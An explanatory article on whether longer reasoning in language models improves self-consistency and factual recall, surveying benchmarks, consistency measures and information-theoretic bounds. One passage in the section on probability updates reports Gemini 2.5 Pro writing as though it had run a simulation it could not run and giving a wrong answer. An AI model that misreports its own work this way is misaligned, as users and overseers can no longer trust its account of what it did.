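# Longer reasoning in language models: what it does for consistency and for factual knowledge

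## How does being consistent differ from knowing the facts?

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, which also store whatever the model has learned about the world.

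A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text before its final answer. That text is the reasoning trace, and "thinking", for these systems, means producing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually open account of the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave a model problems in maths, coding and logic, and told it to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program checked the final answer. The model earned reward for being right and for keeping to the format, and nothing in the reward touched the content of the reasoning. As training went on, the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (These figures belong to a first version, R1-Zero. The released DeepSeek-R1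 went through further rounds of training, partly to make its traces readable.)

A maths problem contains what a solver needs to work out the answer, so it makes sense that longer reasoning would help. It's much less obvious that longer reasoning helps with a fact that a model either remembers or doesn't, or that it stops the model from contradicting itself between answers. People easily confuse these two questions, because a source that never contradicts itself sounds knowledgeable.

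### How users make a trace longer

Most companies now let developers choose how much a model thinks. OpenAI's developer guide lists effort settings from "none" to "max", though a given model may not support all of them, and gives the length of a reasoning trace as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Users pay for those tokens but can't read the raw text. Anthropic's *Effort*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, describes five levels and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low setting, Claude still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher setting.

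Some systems let users set a thinking budget in tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts budgets from 128 to 32,768 tokens, though the model may use more or less than the amount set. For Gemini 3, Google recommends choosing a thinking level instead. Several recent Claude models reject fixed budgets, according to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Adaptive thinking*.

Researchers who can run a model on their own machines can use a cruder method, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) named budget forcing in *s1*. When the model is about to end its trace, the software blocks the end marker and appends "Wait", which makes the model continue. In their example, the model is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It goes through the letters, counts 2 and is about to stop. After the forced "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3. On AIME 2024, the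 technique raised their model's score from 50% to 57%. The gains flattened out at about six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often can send a model into a repetitive loop.

The question contained everything the model needed to fix its raspberry mistake. By contrast, a model can't find the answer to "Where was DeepMind founded?" (London) by rereading the question. Google gives this question as an example of a request that needs no thinking.

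### Kinds of consistency, and one overworked word

Repeat consistency means giving answers with the same meaning, even if the wording varies, when asked the same question several times. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) applies a strict version to wrong answers. It draws 15 random samples, adds the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest token, and requires all 16 to mean the same thing. If a researcher sets the sampling randomness high enough, the model will produce tokens it normally avoids and look more erratic than it is in ordinary use.

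Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer when the question is reworded or reformatted. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues tested it in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ...". A model that completes one with NBC and the other with ABC is inconsistent. Two different answers can both be correct, though, such as a city and its country for someone's birthplace, or Albania and Bulgaria for a country that borders Greece.

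A model is logically consistent if its answers to related questions can all be true together. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, describe failures from older models. One model answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?". Another answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

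All three kinds compare one answer with another. With reasoning models, we can also ask whether an answer agrees with the trace that came before it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) counts a response as consistent if a reader can follow a line of thought from the reasoning to the answer. Failures include reversal, where the answer differs from the trace's conclusion, and abandonment, where the answer ignores considerations raised in the trace. Such gaps are common, at least when models fail. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong number, and in 434 of them that number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Sometimes the number appeared before any counting had begun. Some companies show only a summary of the trace, so missing text may explain some of these cases. The trace can also fail to support a correct answer,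 which *Beg to Differ* (2025) treats as a separate category.

The literature uses "self-consistency" for nearly all of this. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) use it for a method that samples many traces and keeps the most common final answer. Majority voting is a clearer name for that. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, the term refers to repeat consistency. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, use it for freedom from contradiction, and *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) uses it for two other logical properties. In their survey of the field, *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) criticize the lack of an agreed definition of consistency, but they also use "self-consistency" both for explanations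 that stay stable across similar inputs and for agreement between trace and answer. A claim that a technique "improves self-consistency" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers measured.

### What counts as knowing a fact

Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its weights, without a search engine or a supplied document. A closed-book question is one the model has to answer from parametric knowledge alone.

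The standard collection of such questions is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno. One person wrote each question and its answer, a second person answered it independently, and the team kept the question only if the two answers agreed. The writer also had to confirm that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, so the set is hard by design.

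A language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, because hedging doesn't excuse contradicting the reference answer. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

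These grades give three rates. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, calculate them as shares of all questions: accuracy is the share answered correctly, the hallucination rate is the share answered wrongly, and the rest are abstentions. The three add up to 100%, and no one of them is enough alone. In Wei and colleagues' tests GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, and almost never declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 28.9% right, but it declined 35.0% of the questions and got 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o produced more true answers, and also far more false ones. Counting only the questions each model attempted, Claude comes out ahead, with 44.5% correct against 38.0%. (A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would be perfectly consistent and would never be wrong, and its accuracy would be zero.)

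Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and cut the set to 1,000 questions. Many of the remaining questions are obscure, so a model may never have seen the answers in training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test that reduces this uncertainty by requiring Wikipedia to support every answer, since models have very probably trained on Wikipedia. Even on that test, a wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked.

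### Five events, ten questions

A small example shows the difference between being consistent and knowing the facts. Someone asks a model which event came first in every pair drawn from these five: the Battle of Hastings (1066), the fall of Constantinople (1453), the storming of the Bastille (1789), the sinking of the Titanic (1912) and the first Moon landing (1969). There are 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, each with two possible answers, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers.

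Most of those sheets contain a contradiction. The smallest possible one is a loop of three: Hastings before Constantinople, Constantinople before the Bastille, and the Bastille before Hastings. A sheet with no loops puts the five events in a single order from earliest to latest, and each order determines all ten answers. Five events can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so 120 of the 1,024 sheets, about 12%, are consistent, and only one of those has every answer right.

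Now suppose the model has the events in exactly the reverse order, with the Moon landing first and Hastings last. Its ten answers about which event came first are consistent with each other, but all ten are wrong. It could give the same answers tomorrow, or if the questions were worded differently, and so pass a test of every kind of consistency.

Each of the 120 possible orders has a reverse, and an order and its reverse always score ten points between them. Contradiction-free answer sheets therefore average five out of ten, the same as answering by coin flip.

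The information that consistency leaves out can be measured in bits, where one bit is the amount that halves the possibilities. Picking the true sheet out of 1,024 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Learning that the sheet contains no contradiction cuts the possibilities to 120, which provides log₂ (1,024 / 120), or about 3.1 bits. The other 6.9 bits have to come from knowing some history. In practice, seven comparisons are enough to sort any five items if each is chosen in light of the earlier results, and the other three answers then follow by logic. A model that has seven suitable facts and reasons well can therefore get all ten answers right. With no facts, good reasoning produces a consistent but arbitrary order.

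Checking for contradictions catches some mistakes. If one answer on the correct sheet is flipped, the check catches it only when the two events are not neighbours in time. Flipping Hastings and the Moon landing creates a loop, because three other events lie between them. Flipping the Titanic and the Moon landing only swaps two neighbours, so the answers still form a consistent order. Four of the ten pairs are neighbours, so the check catches six of the ten possible single mistakes. Each of those six sheets contradicts itself but scores nine out of ten, while the reversed sheet is consistent and scores zero. Lin and colleagues base their inconsistency score on before-and-after questions of this kind.

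### What truth guarantees, and what consistency doesn't

A set of true answers is always consistent, because the facts they describe all hold at once. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one answer is false, though it doesn't show which. But consistent answers can also be false. Lin and colleagues imagine a model with a meticulously coherent world in which every country is at the North Pole and covers one square metre. Because a consistency check without an answer key can't confirm that answers are true, Cheng and colleagues go too far when they write that one can verify a logically consistent model's correctness directly, without complicated benchmarks.

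The Seinfeld sentences can show all four combinations. The correct answer is NBC. In each cell below, the first answer completes "originally aired on" and the second completes "premiered on". "Right" or "wrong" refers to the first answer.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | NBC, then NBC | ABC, then ABC |
| **Inconsistent** | NBC, then ABC | ABC, then CBS |

"Right" here describes only the first answer. If it had to cover both, the bottom-left cell would be empty, because two different answers can't both be correct. A benchmark that asks only the first question scores NBC-then-NBC and NBC-then-ABC the same. A paraphrase test with no answer key gives ABC-then-ABC a perfect score, even though ABC is wrong.

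Elazar and colleagues measured correctness separately from consistency. For comparison, they included a rule that ignores the subject of the sentence and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, a language model of the time, was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate. The two properties were related in their data, however. BERT-large's answers agreed across 65.2% of the pairs of wordings for facts it got right under at least one wording, and 48.1% for facts it never got right.

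## Do reasoning models contradict themselves less?

Some reasoning models contradict themselves less than ordinary models on some kinds of question. In the most direct comparison, Lin and colleagues asked twelve models which of two things came first, or which lay further north or east, and checked whether each model's answers could all be true together. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. But several reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones in the same experiments, and the results of studies from 2026 are just as mixed. Much depends on whether the prompt supplies the facts or the model must recall them, and on whether the answers come from one chat or several.

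### Counting contradictions

The scoring method extends the Hastings-to-Moon-landing example to larger sets. For a set of 20 historical figures, the researchers ask the model which person in each pair was born earlier. They ask about every pair twice, once with each name first, and put each question in a separate prompt. Each answer becomes an arrow from the person the model says was born earlier to the other person. Together, the 380 answers form a directed graph, a set of points connected by arrows.

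As with the five events, consistent answers put everyone in a single order, and contradictory answers form loops. The researchers ask about each pair twice, so a loop can now have as few as two arrows. For example, the model puts the Norman writer Wace before the poet Hugh Primas when Wace's name comes first in the question, and after him when it comes second.

The inconsistency score is the smallest number of arrows that must be reversed to remove every loop, divided by the number of pairs (190 here). A model that always answered "before", whichever name came first, would score 100%, because one arrow in each pair would have to be reversed. Finding the smallest number is computationally hard in general, so Lin and colleagues estimate it. They rank the people by how many arrows point at them and count the arrows that run against the ranking, which can overstate the inconsistency but not understate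 it. A second method starts with a consistent line-up and shifts people along it to fit the model's answers as well as it can. The two methods' scores correlate at 0.98.

### Dates and places from memory

The table gives inconsistency scores, in percent, for five sets of real people, works and places. Lower scores are better. Places have two scores, one for east–west comparisons and one for north–south.

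| | Artworks | Ancient figures | Recent figures | US cities | US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** (reasoning) | 3.68 | 9.50 | 1.05 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 8.42 | 18.47 | 4.22 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 |
| **o1-mini** (reasoning) | 21.93 | 36.84 | 14.48 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 2.3 / 2.7 |
| **o4-mini** (reasoning) | 14.74 | 14.74 | 3.68 | 0.5 / 1.1 | 0.7 / 1.8 |
| **GPT-4o** | 4.21 | 13.68 | 1.07 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

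R1 contradicts itself about half as often as V3 on artworks and on figures labeled "ancient" (who are actually medieval), and about a quarter as often on recent figures. On artworks, R1 has 7 reversals in 190 pairs and V3 has 16. The two models tie on US cities and states, where both make almost no contradictions.

Every model was prompted to analyse the two items step by step before answering, so V3 wrote out some reasoning too, and this isn't a clean test of thinking against not thinking. R1 differs from V3 in its reasoning training, which rewarded correct answers and during which its traces grew long.

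When Lin and colleagues read the contradictory responses, they found several causes. Sometimes a model gave different dates for the same event in different prompts. Some models favoured one answer, such as "before". Others correctly worked out where B stood relative to A, but failed to reverse the relation when the question was about A relative to B. Many also made mistakes comparing negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°. A longer trace gives a model more chances to correct a missed reversal or a faulty comparison of negative numbers. It's less obvious why it would stop a model from recalling two different birth dates for the same poet.

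R1's consistency doesn't show that its dates are right. For the US states, the researchers rebuilt a map from each model's answers and found that the maps of the more consistent large models looked much like the real one. For three of the models, they also counted how many answers had to change to match reality. V3 needed changes to only 7 of its 1,275 east–west comparisons. The researchers published no such count for R1, or for any large model's dates, so we don't know how closely R1's chronologies match history.

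They also trained two small models on the correct dates and coordinates, then asked the comparison questions again. Qwen2-7B's accuracy on the facts rose on all five sets, by 5 to 25 percentage points, but its comparisons also became more inconsistent on all five, by about 9 to 23 points. Llama-3-8B learned far more, gaining as much as 69 points of accuracy on the US states, but its inconsistency hardly changed.

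### Facts supplied in the prompt

Questions about real dates require both recalling facts and reasoning about them. To remove the need for recall, Lin and colleagues invented maps of 20 places and described each map in the prompt. Only the correct set of answers is consistent with that description, so the inconsistency score on these maps is an error rate.

When the prompt included the coordinates of every place, R1 made no errors, while V3 got 51% of the east–west comparisons and 59% of the north–south comparisons wrong.

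V3 got about half the answers wrong, as coin flips would, which is hard to believe because it compared real US cities with almost no contradictions. The second scoring method ignores the true map and compares a model's answers with one another. By that method, V3's error rate on the same task was only 10% to 12%, so its answers mostly described a single layout, but the wrong one. Marking them against the wrong map would produce that pattern, though the researchers don't discuss the possibility. R1's perfect score stands either way, but the gap between the two models probably exaggerates what reasoning adds. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, also made no errors.

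A harder version gives only the step from each place to the next, so comparing the first place with the last means adding up 19 steps. R1 got about 26% of its answers wrong, and GPT-4o about 72%. The smaller reasoning models did best, with o1-mini wrong on 6% and o4-mini on 0% to 3%. The gaps were narrower on a family tree of 11 people, where the model had to work out every relationship from ten given ones. R1 got 9.8% wrong, V3 10.8%, GPT-4o 13.7% and o4-mini 2.0%. R1's answers described one person as both a great-grandfather and a grandmother.

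Reasoning models are also better at detecting contradictions in their prompts. Another test gave models chained directions that couldn't all be true, and they could either answer the question or point out the inconsistency. R1 pointed it out 58% of the time, compared with 38% for V3. The reasoning models o4-mini and o1-mini did so 99% and 91% of the time, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

### Reasoning models that do worse

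o1-mini was excellent at spotting a contradiction within a prompt, but it produced about five times as many contradictions as GPT-4o across separate questions about artworks. It did worse than GPT-4o on all five real-world sets.

The most likely explanation is a gap in knowledge. A model that has learned a date imperfectly may produce a different one each time, and careful reasoning from different dates leads to different answers. The results on the chained maps fit this explanation, since o1-mini easily beat GPT-4o once the prompt supplied the facts. But Lin and colleagues didn't test it, and the two models differ in more than their use of reasoning.

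The small "distilled" R1 models show much the same pattern. DeepSeek made them by training small models on text that R1 had written, so they learned to produce similar traces without gaining R1's knowledge. On artworks, the 8-billion-parameter version had an inconsistency score of 56%, compared with 24% for Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 64%, compared with 23% for Qwen2-7B. Each distilled model was worse than its ordinary counterpart on four of the seven real-world scores, but better on the east–west comparisons of cities and states. When the prompt included map coordinates, the 8-billion version made fewer errors than Llama-3-8B (30% compared with 59% on the east–west comparisons).

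### Rewording a logic question

In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) switched reasoning on and off in each of two OpenAI models. This removes most of the other explanations that are always possible when comparing two different models.

The test has 350 families of five questions. In one family, the base question gives the premises that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, and the model must say whether the ground is wet. The second version replaces the rule with its contrapositive (if the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining), which means the same thing. The third uses a double negative, the fourth requires the model to say whether the ground is *not* wet, and the fifth changes only the surface wording. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five versions correctly.

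With reasoning off, the smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, got 98.9% of the base questions right but only 60.3% of the families. High reasoning effort raised the family score to 85.4% but slightly lowered accuracy on the base questions, to 96.0%. Telling the model to think step by step, with its reasoning mode still off, raised the family score only to 61.7%.

The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% both with and without reasoning, but its results on some types of question changed greatly. With reasoning, the share of consistent families rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations, such as "it is not the case that it is not true", and fell from 92% to 20% on questions about the quantifiers "all" and "some". The model had become too cautious on the 250 quantifier questions. It answered "Cannot be determined" 5 times without reasoning and 119 times with it, and that answer was wrong every time. Excluding the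 quantifier families, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

However, the family score measures both consistency and correctness. A model that answered "Cannot be determined" to all five versions would be perfectly consistent and still fail. Consistent wrong answers may explain some of the drop on quantifiers, but not all of it. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 38 of the 50 double-negation questions but only 24 of the 50 base questions, so in at least 14 families it gave different answers to two equivalent questions.

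In *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues (2025) measure consistency separately from factual accuracy. They asked models from four families groups of equivalent yes-or-no questions, for example about whether every orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon, and took the expected answers from Wikidata, a public database. They counted a group as inconsistent if a model mixed yes and no answers, and used a separate label if the answers were uniform but conflicted with Wikidata. About 10% of the groups were inconsistent, and about 2% had uniform answers that conflicted with the database. Larger and newer models did little better. This comparison covers model size and version, not reasoning, but it gives little reason to expect general improvements in models to eliminate contradictions.

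### Longer chains of logic

One might expect thinking to help most on problems with many steps. In *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, He, Rong and colleagues (2025) built logic puzzles of increasing depth, meaning more layers of inference. The puzzles combine unrelated statements about things like coral reefs and olive oil, so general knowledge doesn't help. Each logical structure comes in five versions with different statements, and a model counts as consistent on that structure only if it solves all five.

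R1 managed this for 70% of the structures at depth 1, 10% at depth 5, 5% at depth 7 and none at depth 8. No other existing model did better at depths 7 and 8. Averaged over all eight depths, R1 beat V3 by 22% to 2%, but o4-mini barely beat GPT-4o, 11% to 10%. The researchers found that o4-mini answered "Unknown" too often, much as GPT-5.4 did on quantifiers.

The scores near zero are weaker evidence of self-contradiction than they look, because a model that failed all five versions of a structure in the same way would also score zero. R1 solved only 7% of the individual puzzles at depth 8, so its rate of solving all five versions could be no higher than that. The test does show that R1's advantage over V3 nearly disappears once the puzzles get hard enough.

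### Asking the same question again

Repeat consistency is a separate matter from logical consistency, and thinking does less for it in the one direct test here. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, used 100 brainteasers. In one, someone has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. (The car has to get there too.)

Extended thinking raised accuracy by about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in every run rose only from 63% to 64%, so most of its extra correct answers weren't dependable. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 71% to 74%. The test had 100 questions, so these gains amount to one question for GPT-5.4 and three for Claude Opus 4.6. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the total of 300 responses per model implies three, and it is easier to get a question right three times in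 a row than ten.

### Dutch books

Probabilities can contradict each other too. An old test for this is whether they allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Suppose exactly one of A and B will happen, and a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. By those probabilities, a ticket that pays $1 if A happens is worth 60 cents, and a similar ticket on B is worth 50 cents. A forecaster who buys both at those prices pays $1.10 and gets back exactly $1, losing ten cents whatever happens.

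The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, exists exactly when the probabilities behind the bets break the rules of probability. Looking for a Dutch book therefore tests consistency without an answer key, like looking for loops in a set of dates. Neither test detects beliefs that are consistent but wrong, such as someone's certainty that every share price will rise by 150% tomorrow.

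Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the test to stock market forecasts from 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns, divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, and asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges. They asked each of these 14 questions in a separate session. They then measured the profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee.

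In one case the model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but it gave the combined range a probability of 0.8167. Someone could buy bets on the two separate ranges, sell a bet on the combined one, and make a guaranteed profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied far less, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Each model ran on its default reasoning setting, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

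Most of these contradictions in GPT-OSS-120B don't come from the randomness in how it picks tokens. It gave the same answer in all five passes on 95% of the questions, so its repeat consistency is high, but its probabilities still don't add up. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, made its probabilities less coherent. The worst remarks, such as an uninformed guess that the probability was around 70%, increased incoherence about tenfold.

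### One chat or several

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, the incoherence almost vanished, leaving about as much as rounding would produce.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found the same thing with questions about future events. They looked for three kinds of inconsistency: giving different probabilities to two wordings of the same event, giving a narrow event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it, and giving probabilities that don't add up to 1 across a complete set of alternatives. When each question was asked in a separate chat, the inconsistency rate was above 50% for almost every combination of model and kind of inconsistency. Within a single chat, it fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4, both of which are reasoning models. It also fell markedly for Qwen 2.5,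 which isn't a reasoning model, so having the earlier answers in the same chat accounts for much of the improvement.

A reasoning trace exists only in the chat where the model wrote it. Within that chat, the model can refer to its earlier answers and make the next one fit. In a new chat, it has only its weights and the new question, so its answers agree across chats only if it independently reaches compatible conclusions each time.

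A model's answers to separate prompts will agree if each prompt contains all the facts and the model reasons correctly, because it then reaches the true answer every time, and true answers can't contradict each other. This is why GPT-5.4-mini could become more consistent across reworded logic questions, and why R1's answers about maps with coordinates agreed perfectly even though each question had its own prompt.

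Filbry and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off in a test of how models revise probabilities given new evidence. Bayes' rule determines exactly how much the probability of each hypothesis should change. In one task, the model had to identify a fictional protein from a lab result, and the prompt contained all the necessary numbers. The correct probabilities for the two leading candidates were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and the exact correct values with it.

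A purer test of consistency used the game of 20 Questions. It compared each model's probabilities for the animals with those implied by its own judgments about the individual clues, so it didn't matter whether the judgments were true. Reasoning made all three models tested more consistent, and Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten clues.

Reasoning had limits even when everything was in one prompt. A harder version of the protein task has no exact formula and needs a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out but could not run code. It wrote as though it had run the simulation, and gave 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. With a code tool, it came close to the right answer.

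### Different users and different languages

In ordinary use, separate chats are often with different people. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control and housing costs, using prompts that described 100 different users. They measured how similar the lists were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Reasoning had no clear effect on the scores. A version of R1 scored 0.834, slightly below two later V3 models (0.868 and 0.865). Grok-4 scored highest (0.914) and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest (0.672), and both are reasoning models. The scores measure how much answers vary more than whether they contradict each other, since two people can receive different facts that are all true.

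Changing the language of the question makes a larger difference. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on the same multiple-choice questions in 15 languages and asked them to think in the language of the question. Of the questions that a 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 got right in at least one of English and German, it got 78% right in both. The equivalent share was 35% for English and Swahili, and 27% for English and Yoruba.

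Lower accuracy accounts for much of that fall. The model got 78% of the questions right in English and only 28% in Yoruba, so the score for that pair couldn't have been higher than about 36%. The researchers also inserted traces from one language into the same question in another, and found that the quality of traces varied a lot between languages. Even with an identical trace, accuracy depended on the language of the question. The results show that having a trace isn't enough to close the gap between languages, but they can't show whether thinking narrows or widens it, because every model in the study is a reasoning model.

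### Where the claim holds

The claim that reasoning models contradict themselves less is best supported for questions that supply the facts needed to answer them, such as maps with coordinates, reworded logic problems and probability updates. Even for these questions, it holds only when the model is capable and the problem isn't too deep. GPT-5.4's trouble with quantifiers shows that reasoning can introduce a new kind of mistake while removing an old one.

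The evidence that reasoning models contradict themselves less on facts they have to recall is mainly R1's lead over V3 on dates. That lead is real, but it doesn't extend to reasoning models in general, since o1-mini and the distilled models often did worse than ordinary ones. Asking for related answers together in one chat usually does more to make them agree than choosing a model that thinks for longer.

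## Can longer thinking supply a fact the model never learned?

Longer thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned, unless the fact follows from other things it learned. Without a search engine or a supplied document, a model has only its weights and the question to work from. If neither contains information about the answer, the model's reasoning can't either, however long it gets.

Zhao and colleagues turned this into a theorem about test-time scaling, which means using more computation when answering a question. They also tested 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions. Longer thinking rarely made a model more accurate and often led to more wrong answers. The theorem and the experiments support each other less than one might expect, because the theorem is about facts missing from the weights, and nobody knows how many of the test questions were about such facts.

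### Facts that can't be worked out

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their main example of what they call arbitrary facts. A person's name doesn't reveal the date, and knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

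*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones such as arithmetic. A model that has never seen the product of two particular numbers can still multiply them.

In the formal version, each question has a list of possible answers that are equally likely to be right before any evidence comes in, and its answer is independent of the answers to all other questions. This is the worst case, and few real questions fit it exactly.

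### From the truth to the answer

To apply information theory here, we have to treat the truth as something that could have turned out differently. Suppose someone assigns every person a birthday at random, people write documents mentioning some of those birthdays, and a company trains a model on the documents. A different assignment would have led to different documents and perhaps different weights, but the weights don't change once training ends.

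Zhao and colleagues then describe thinking as a procedure applied to this fixed model. The procedure sends the model some text, uses the response to choose what to send next, and repeats this as often as the budget allows. It then produces a final answer from the transcript of everything sent and received. Both a single long reasoning trace and majority voting fit this description. The procedure can use the model's token probabilities, but it cannot search the web or consult any other outside source.

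This gives a chain:

truth → model → transcript → answer

The person's real birthday can affect the transcript only through the model's weights. Each response depends only on the weights, the text sent to the model and chance, and each new piece of text sent depends only on what came before it. So if an observer already knew the weights exactly, learning the real birthday wouldn't help them predict any of the transcript. The proof shows this one round at a time.

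Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, information about the first item in such a chain can shrink at each later step but can't grow:

I(truth; answer) ≤ I(truth; transcript) ≤ I(truth; model)

Training determines the quantity on the right, and the length of the reasoning trace doesn't affect it. If the training documents contained nothing about a particular birthday, that quantity is zero, even after 30,000 tokens of thinking.

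*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tests models on obscure facts such as the founding years of institutions, finds that factual knowledge grows with the number of parameters. It finds no sign that newer models know more than older ones of the same size.

The same argument applies outside factual recall. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) considers a pupil whose wrong answer in algebra fits several different misconceptions. However long a model reasons about that one answer, it gains no information about which misconception the pupil has, but it can gain some by asking the pupil another question.

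### How often the model must be wrong

Fano's inequality converts a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. If a question has m equally likely answers, and the model holds I bits of information about which is right, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

With 1,000 possible answers, log₂ m is about 9.97. A model with no information about the answer therefore errs at least 1 − 1/9.97 of the time, or about 90%. With 3 bits of information, the minimum falls to 1 − 4/9.97, or about 60%.

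The first of these figures is loose. Someone guessing blindly among 1,000 answers is wrong 99.9% of the time, not 90%. The gap arises because the proof takes a shortcut and allows a full bit for uncertainty about whether the answer is right, when there is hardly any such uncertainty if the answer is almost certainly wrong. The shortcut makes the bound useless for a yes-or-no question. Since log₂ 2 is 1, the minimum error rate for a model with no information comes out as zero, although a coin flip would be wrong half the time.

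The bound is much tighter at 3 bits. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, has almost exactly 3 bits of information about the truth. A model that has narrowed the 1,000 candidates to 125 and can't choose among them also has 3 bits, but its best guess is wrong 99.2% of the time. The bound is the best result that any amount of thinking could achieve with that much information, and a real model may do far worse.

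This formula counts "I don't know" as an error, so the bound limits accuracy. With 1,000 possible answers and no information about which is correct, accuracy can't exceed about 10%. A model that answers 80% of such questions must therefore get at least 70% of all of them wrong, but it could avoid wrong answers entirely by declining every question. Whether thinking causes more hallucinations depends on whether it makes the model more willing to answer, which no theorem about information settles. Zhao and colleagues make this point, and *Probe Before You Preach* similarly warns that its result doesn't imply that longer reasoning makes a model overconfident.

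### Where the argument stops

Many facts follow from other facts. One test question is "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" A model may never have read a sentence that connects the album to Picasso's death, but it can work out the answer if it knows that Picasso died in 1973 and that *The Dark Side of the Moon* came out that year. Both facts are already in its weights, and the model needs to do some thinking to combine them.

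In practice, some answers are more likely than others. If most of the probability falls on a few candidates, a model can often be right by choosing the most common one, as with the rule that Elazar and colleagues tested. Zhao and colleagues generalize the bound to such cases, and the minimum error rate drops as the answers become more predictable.

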